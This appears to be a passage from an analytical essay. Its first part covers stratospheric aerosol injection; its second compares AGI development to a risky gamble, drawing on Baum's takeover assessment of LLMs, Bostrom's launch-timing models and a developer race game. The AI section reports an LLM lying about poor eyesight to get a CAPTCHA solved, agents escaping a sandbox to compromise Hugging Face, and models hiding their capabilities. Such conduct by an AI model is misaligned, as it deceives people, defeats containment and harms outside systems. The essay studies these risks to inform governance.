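The philosopher John Halstead reached a similar view in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Research and Existential Risk* (2018). He thought critics had overstated the danger of termination shock and of one country acting alone. He worried more about conflict between states over SAI, although he found that risk very hard to quantify. He tentatively supported research, starting with security and governance.

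In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, a chapter first published as an article in 2021, Tang and Kemp (2024) reply that Parker and Irvine expect too much of governments in a crisis. During the COVID-19 pandemic, three billion more vaccine doses would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits and cost at most $120 billion, yet production stayed low. After a nuclear war, leaders would have to restart SAI within months while trying to feed people and find out who was still alive.

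Tang and Kemp add a danger that earlier work had missed. A solar storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859 could knock out electricity, satellites and aviation in many countries for months or even years. Spare aircraft on another continent offer little protection, because the storm could disable them too. They cite estimates of 0.46% to 20.3% for the chance of such a storm in a decade or so, which would be about 5% to 90% over a century. However, a solar storm would probably leave far more survivors than a nuclear war, so termination shock might be less likely to end civilization after a storm than after a war.

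Tang and Kemp see the main danger of SAI as latent risk, meaning danger that stays dormant until something else weakens society. SAI makes the likely outcomes of climate change milder and the unlikely ones much worse. They think its worst case is worse than that of climate change, but they do not say which is the greater risk overall. They think limited, well-coordinated SAI would probably be beneficial, but they fear that governments are more likely to turn to it in an emergency, when they are already divided and want a lot of cooling.

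Parker and Irvine's case is convincing for local disasters, and for any SAI programme that cools the planet by only a few tenths of a degree. It is weaker for the disasters that concerned Baum, because backups protect best against collapses that humanity would probably survive anyway. The few collapses that still stop SAI are likely to be the worst. In the earlier example, SAI became safer than abstaining when only a tenth of collapses stopped it. If termination shock after those collapses added a 10% chance of permanent destruction instead of 2%, the right side would rise to about 10 in 10,000, and abstaining would again be slightly safer.

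### Research, companies and rules in 2026

Nobody yet knows whether the world could ever use SAI responsibly, according to Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*. Her plan has 45 research activities, which Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* arranges in phases:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review of existing evidence | 2–3 years | $30–75 million |
| Small outdoor experiments on particles | 4–8 years | $70–150 million |
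| Tests of how particles spread worldwide | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion |
| Monitored cooling | Ongoing | Not yet estimated |

The last phase, monitored cooling, is already a form of SAI, which shows why Baum and colleagues worried about temptation. However, researchers could stop a very small programme without causing termination shock. Others think the evidence is already enough to reject the idea. Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) lists a May working paper from the UN Environment Programme. According to the paper's title, science does not support SRM, the wider family of sunlight-reflecting methods, as a viable climate solution.

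Most research is still modelling. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* reports that some outdoor experiments have been cancelled because of public opposition, while similar work continues less visibly. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £57 million on 26 projects from 2026 to 2029, according to the American Academy's primer. Only a few involve outdoor experiments. In one, which SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* lists as upcoming, a balloon will hold a box of mineral dust at an altitude of 15 to 22 kilometres for up to a few weeks. The dust will stay in the box and return to the laboratory.

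Private companies are less open. Young reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) that Stardust, a US-Israeli startup, has raised that sum and wants governments as customers. A newsletter, *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, reported that the company planned airborne experiments for April 2026 and hoped to begin SAI by the end of the decade. According to SRM360's *Stardust*, the company appears to have done some outdoor experiments, but their dates and location are undisclosed. Cynthia Scharf of the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, told the German broadcaster DW that she worried about private money that is "not accountable to anyone".

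Make Sunsets, a Californian startup that sells "cooling credits", had 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to Kloosterman in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026). Its operations are far too small for a halt to affect the climate. But a company with so little cash could not safely run SAI on a planetary scale. Baum and colleagues imagined running out of money as one of the ways a lone operator could fail.

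Since 2023, legislators in 38 US states have introduced 133 bills against SRM, weather modification or both, according to the University of Houston Law Center (2026). Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* counts 70 bills in 29 states in a single session, one of which became law. That law may be a fourth ban if the session was in 2026. State bans resemble Ulysses' ropes, but they apply only within those states.

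Scientists and funders are discussing SAI more openly. More than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026 (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for research on solar geoengineering. The field remains divided over money, governance and whether anyone should ever use the technology.

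International rules on geoengineering are weak. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to hold off on geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, with an exception for small-scale research, but the request is not legally binding. Lazard reports that countries have since proposed two resolutions on SRM at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. Parker and Irvine's safeguards would require much more cooperation. Several powerful countries would have to agree on how much to cool the planet, maintain spare fleets for decades, and be ready to use them within months of a disaster.

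## The dilemma applied to advanced AI, 2014 to 2026

Governments that came to regret stratospheric aerosol injection could phase it out over a century or so, but people who regretted building AGI might be unable to switch it off, because a capable enough system could stop them. Baum's 2014 argument for this was that intelligence brings power, so the most intelligent beings tend to end up in charge, and that an AGI could become vastly more intelligent than people. This would be especially likely if it could design a better AGI, which would design a better one still.

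If both premises hold, the outcome depends on the system's goals. An AGI with suitable goals could solve many human problems. Baum wrote that an AGI with unsuitable goals would probably kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing whatever goal its programmers had given it. For example, an AGI built to excel at chess might turn the whole planet into a computer for finding better moves.

Neither premise is certain. Intelligence and power are only loosely linked among people, since the most intelligent rarely rule, though humans do dominate less intelligent animals. In 2014, nobody knew whether an AI could keep redesigning itself, or how fast. Baum thought the dilemma existed as long as the argument had some chance of being right. On *Updates*, his website's news page, he describes the paper as an introduction for a broad audience, particularly undergraduates, and its account of takeover is correspondingly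 brief.

### Why not simply refuse?

Not building AGI would keep humanity in control of its own fate, but Baum saw three complications. Two of them are that not building it would give up potentially immense benefits, such as an end to poverty and pollution, and would leave humanity exposed to nuclear war, global warming and other threats that a successful AGI might remove. His examples with 50%, 51% and 60% odds illustrate these two points.

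The third complication, a practical one, is that preventing AGI might mean giving up advanced computers and some useful narrow AI (AI that works only in specific domains). Nuclear weapons require exotic materials, but an AGI could run on any sufficiently powerful computer. Baum compared this to the 2014 film *Transcendence*, in which people stop an AGI by sacrificing the internet. He thought one could argue that they should have kept the AGI and hoped for the best.

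This complication has become more serious since 2014, when Baum's example of valuable narrow AI was the driverless car, a clearly different product from an AGI. Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT, blur that distinction, because the same systems that companies use for everyday work have made people worry about AI takeover.

### Seven ingredients of a takeover

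Baum's *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024) compares LLMs with seven characteristics that an AI might need for a takeover. Six are abilities based on a list in philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the seventh is having dangerous goals. In Baum's simplified model, the risk is the probability that the AI could take over multiplied by the probability that, if it could, it would do so with catastrophic results.

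| Characteristic | Evidence in 2024 | Baum's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | LLMs wrote coding problems and improved by training on them | Large gap |
| Strategizing | GPT-4 struggled to write a sentence that made sense with its words reversed | Major weakness |
| Social manipulation | An LLM pretended to have poor eyesight so that a worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it | Substantial promise, with limits |
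| Hacking | People used LLMs to find security flaws | Well short, because the LLMs were only tools |
| Technology research | LLMs helped chemists, but one science model went offline after three days for inventing false results | Well short |
| Economic productivity | LLMs raised workers' output, especially that of less skilled workers | Substantial promise, with limits |
| Dangerous goals | More resources could in principle help an LLM predict text | Undecided |

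Baum concluded that the LLMs of the time had a low, "perhaps very low", probability of being able to take over. He did not rule it out, because researchers might have missed some abilities, nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires, and a deceptive model could pretend to be less capable than it is.

On his website, Baum (2026) summarizes the paper as finding that LLMs "fell short across all seven". The paper is less definite about goals. An LLM that only recognizes patterns in text might have no notion of seizing resources in the outside world, which would make its goals harmless. But Baum points out that such a model probably couldn't take over anyway, and a model that understood the world well enough to take over might have dangerous goals.

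Baum's assessment of future models relied partly on doubts about deep learning, the technique behind LLMs. Experts disagreed on whether making these systems larger would be enough to reach human-level ability. He thought deep learning probably had fundamental limits, but warned against relying on any one expert's view, including his own. In April 2025 he was still sceptical, citing the theory that LLMs are "bags of heuristics", or large collections of rules of thumb. His April 2026 commentary described the previous year's progress as mixed and proposed a strategy suited to the difficult politics of the United States.

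Later models have made the 2024 assessment out of date, most clearly on hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models succeeded on about half of their attempts at apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from a tenth in early 2024, according to BISI's summary of the official *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These tests do not measure whether a model would attack anything without being told to.

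Real incidents are more worrying. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, reports that within a few weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. In one of these, in July, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In 2024 Baum pointed to a gap between tools for human hackers and systems that carry out attacks themselves, but that gap has since narrowed a great deal. To get from OpenAI's sandbox into Hugging Face's systems, the agents also had to overcome a series of obstacles, so GPT-4's trouble with reversed sentences is a poor guide to what agents can now plan.

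On intelligence amplification, Baum wrote that he would be much more concerned if existing LLMs did most of the leading work on new ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects self-improving AI to lead quickly to a "country of geniuses in a data center", perhaps as soon as late 2026 or a few years later. A takeover would still require much more than breaking into one company. But Baum based his view that a takeover was far off mostly on observations about the models of 2024, so someone would have to repeat the assessment before relying on it now.

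### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, directly challenges the comparison with Russian roulette. He argues that developing superintelligence is more like "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence might find cures. Bostrom is replying to Hunt and Yampolskiy, among others, and does not mention Baum.

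Baum's version of the game already allows for a sick player with little time left, and he also stressed that refusing to play could be dangerous. The important difference is that the illness represents a threat to civilization for Baum, while for Bostrom it also represents the mortality of each person now alive, which would remain even if civilization were perfectly safe.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and stays there. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

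(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The threshold also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. Discounting future years by 3% a year, a rate Bostrom uses in later models, lowers the original threshold from 97% to about 44%. An improvement in quality of life would raise it again.

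His next model allows people to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *m* be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *n* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk outweighs the chance of dying before the launch. Bostrom's solution implies that the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

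(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *r*)

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work halves it every ten years, which makes *r* about 0.069. People should launch when the risk falls to 26%, after a little under ten years. If safety work is much faster, the wait is shorter. If it is extremely slow, waiting gains them almost nothing, so they should launch at once, or never if the risk is above 97%.

More elaborate versions reach similar results. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a finished AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. He also notes that the old, sick and poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight would favor an earlier date.

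### Which disagreements are about values?

Häggström, who had commented on a draft of Baum's 2014 paper, finds this argument reckless. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make them central to the study of existential risk. Bostrom openly acknowledges leaving them out and defers the perspective that includes them to later work. Häggström replies that an author is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, particularly if the later work might come too late.

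Häggström also points out that in some of Bostrom's cases, it is best to launch immediately even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety work reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% of its current level each year. With any reasonable hope of progress, waiting is better in this model. The result is still hard to accept, and Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less as their lives get longer, and finds that they should wait somewhat longer. But his calculations are based on how long and how well people live, so they leave out much else that people care about, such as whether humanity continues.

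The objection about consent is more fundamental, because a higher life expectancy does not resolve it. A surgeon's patient may refuse an operation that is in his interest, but a launch would expose everyone to the risk, including people who would have refused. Bostrom never discusses consent. Häggström thinks that requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

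The same method shows how much depends on whose survival counts. Someone who cares only about the survival of civilization would replace the 2.5% yearly death rate with the yearly chance that civilization ends. Keep the other numbers from the earlier example, and assume that a successful launch removes all other danger:

| What the decision-maker counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
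|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive | 2.5% | 10 years | 26% |
| Survival of civilization | 1% | 20 years | 13% |
| Survival of civilization | 0.1% | 51 years | 1.4% |

The first two rows differ mainly because of values. Baum counts all later generations, so his priorities are closer to the lower rows. The last two rows share the same values and differ only in one factual assumption, the size of the baseline risk, which changes the best wait by about 30 years. People who agree that future generations matter could still disagree strongly about when to launch.

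Other factual questions affect both sides of the gamble. If LLMs have the fundamental limits that Baum suspected, they are less likely to take over the world, but also less likely to cure ageing. Bostrom criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they disagree with him mainly about how likely disaster is. They regard it as almost certain, and under Bostrom's basic model, a launch would also be unjustified if the risk were high enough.

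### Who decides to launch?

Baum and Bostrom both simplify by treating a launch as one event that somebody chooses for everyone. Baum's later research shows how unrealistic this is. According to his list of publications, he found 45 AGI projects in 30 countries in 2017, and a follow-up with two co-authors found 72 in 37 countries in 2020. Even if only a few of these had a realistic chance of success, individual projects were making the decision, rather than humanity as a whole.

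Having many developers makes a mistake more likely. If ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches a dangerous system is 65%.

Competition can cause the same result even if no one makes a mistake. Imagine two companies that could launch now, with a 50% risk of killing everyone, or wait until the risk falls to 25%. Each company values a future in which it wins the race *k* times as much as one in which its rival wins. If they launch at the same time, each has an equal chance of winning.

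- If one company expects the other to wait, launching now is worth 0.5 × *k* to it. Waiting is worth 0.75 × (1 + *k*)/2. It should launch only if *k* is more than 3.
- If it expects the other to launch now, waiting no longer makes anyone safer. It should launch too if *k* is more than 1.

When *k* is between 1 and 3, both companies will wait if they trust each other and launch if they don't. When *k* is above 3, both will launch, although each would be better off if both waited. An agreement they could verify would solve the problem in the first case, but in the second it would also need penalties for violations.

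A gradual release may have no launch date. In one scenario in Baum's 2024 paper, firms hand over more and more of the economy to AI, with real benefits at first, until people can no longer remove it without severe disruption. Each step might pass a reasonable test even if the whole series would not, as with the ten projects in Stefánsson's argument. But gradual release, unlike a single gamble, lets people learn from early failures, provided they survive them and can still change course.

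Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch, but expects the main tradeoffs to apply anyway. That seems right for the harm from delay. It is less clear for the pause he recommends, which assumes that developers can safely keep and study a finished AGI before deploying it. The July breach is a reason not to take this for granted. If agents can escape a sandbox and damage another company's systems, part of the risk begins when a developer first runs a system, even if nobody outside the company has access to it.

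### Understanding the risk and stopping bad gambles

In his 2014 paper, Baum called for knowledge of the risk and procedures that prevent bad gambles. In 2024 he proposed connecting the two by having researchers monitor AI for progress on the seven characteristics. Clear warning signs could then trigger stronger measures, such as halting development until the danger had been resolved.

The containment failures look like the warning signs Baum had in mind, at least for hacking. The companies and the AI Security Institute disclosed them, which helps with the first requirement, but the second is harder to meet. LawAI describes an event with CSIS, a Washington think tank, at which a member of Congress and other speakers discussed how policymakers might respond. A system like the one Baum proposed would have settled in advance which incidents should stop development and who had the authority to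 stop it.

Better tests would help, but they may not distinguish a tolerable risk from an intolerable one. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. If the risk stayed constant, a system with a 10% risk would pass three tests 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would pass all three 51% of the time. Three passes would therefore reveal little about which system a developer had. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

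Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI development. In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that governments should be prepared to enforce a moratorium by bombing rogue data centres. Baum treated this proposal as a risk-risk tradeoff. China and the United States both lead in AI development and have nuclear weapons, so enforcement could increase the risk of nuclear war. He also thought the LLMs of 2024 were too far from takeover to justify such extreme measures. The objection about LLM capabilities has weakened as models have improved, but the danger of war remains.

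Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong, such as development moving to secret or military programmes, or a temporary halt becoming permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause alone until a competitor catches up, because this needs no enforcement and ends automatically. But he puts the current lead at a few months. If safety work halves the risk every ten years, a three-month pause would reduce a 50% risk only to 49%. The proposal makes sense only if research becomes much faster once AGI exists, which nobody has yet been able to test.

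Baum has changed his mind about who should take part in these decisions. In 2014 he wanted to bring scientists and engineers together with regulators. In July 2026 he wrote that experts like him had cut ordinary citizens out of policymaking and weakened democracy by advising officials directly. He now favours organizing citizens to press for change, and welcomes public opposition to data centres because it is shifting policy and hurting AI companies' business models. Such organizing would fall far short of the worldwide consent that Häggström wants, but it would give people outside the companies some power to refuse.

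It also complicates Baum's earlier suggestion that improving living conditions would make a risky AGI less tempting. In January 2026 he wrote about research finding that many Americans consider the status quo already catastrophic. By the logic of the roulette game, such people should be more willing to gamble, yet opposition to data centres suggests that many Americans are not eager to. They may doubt that they would get the prize. The destitute player in Baum's game keeps the million dollars, but someone who feels that the economy has failed them has little reason to expect a fair share of an AI company's winnings.
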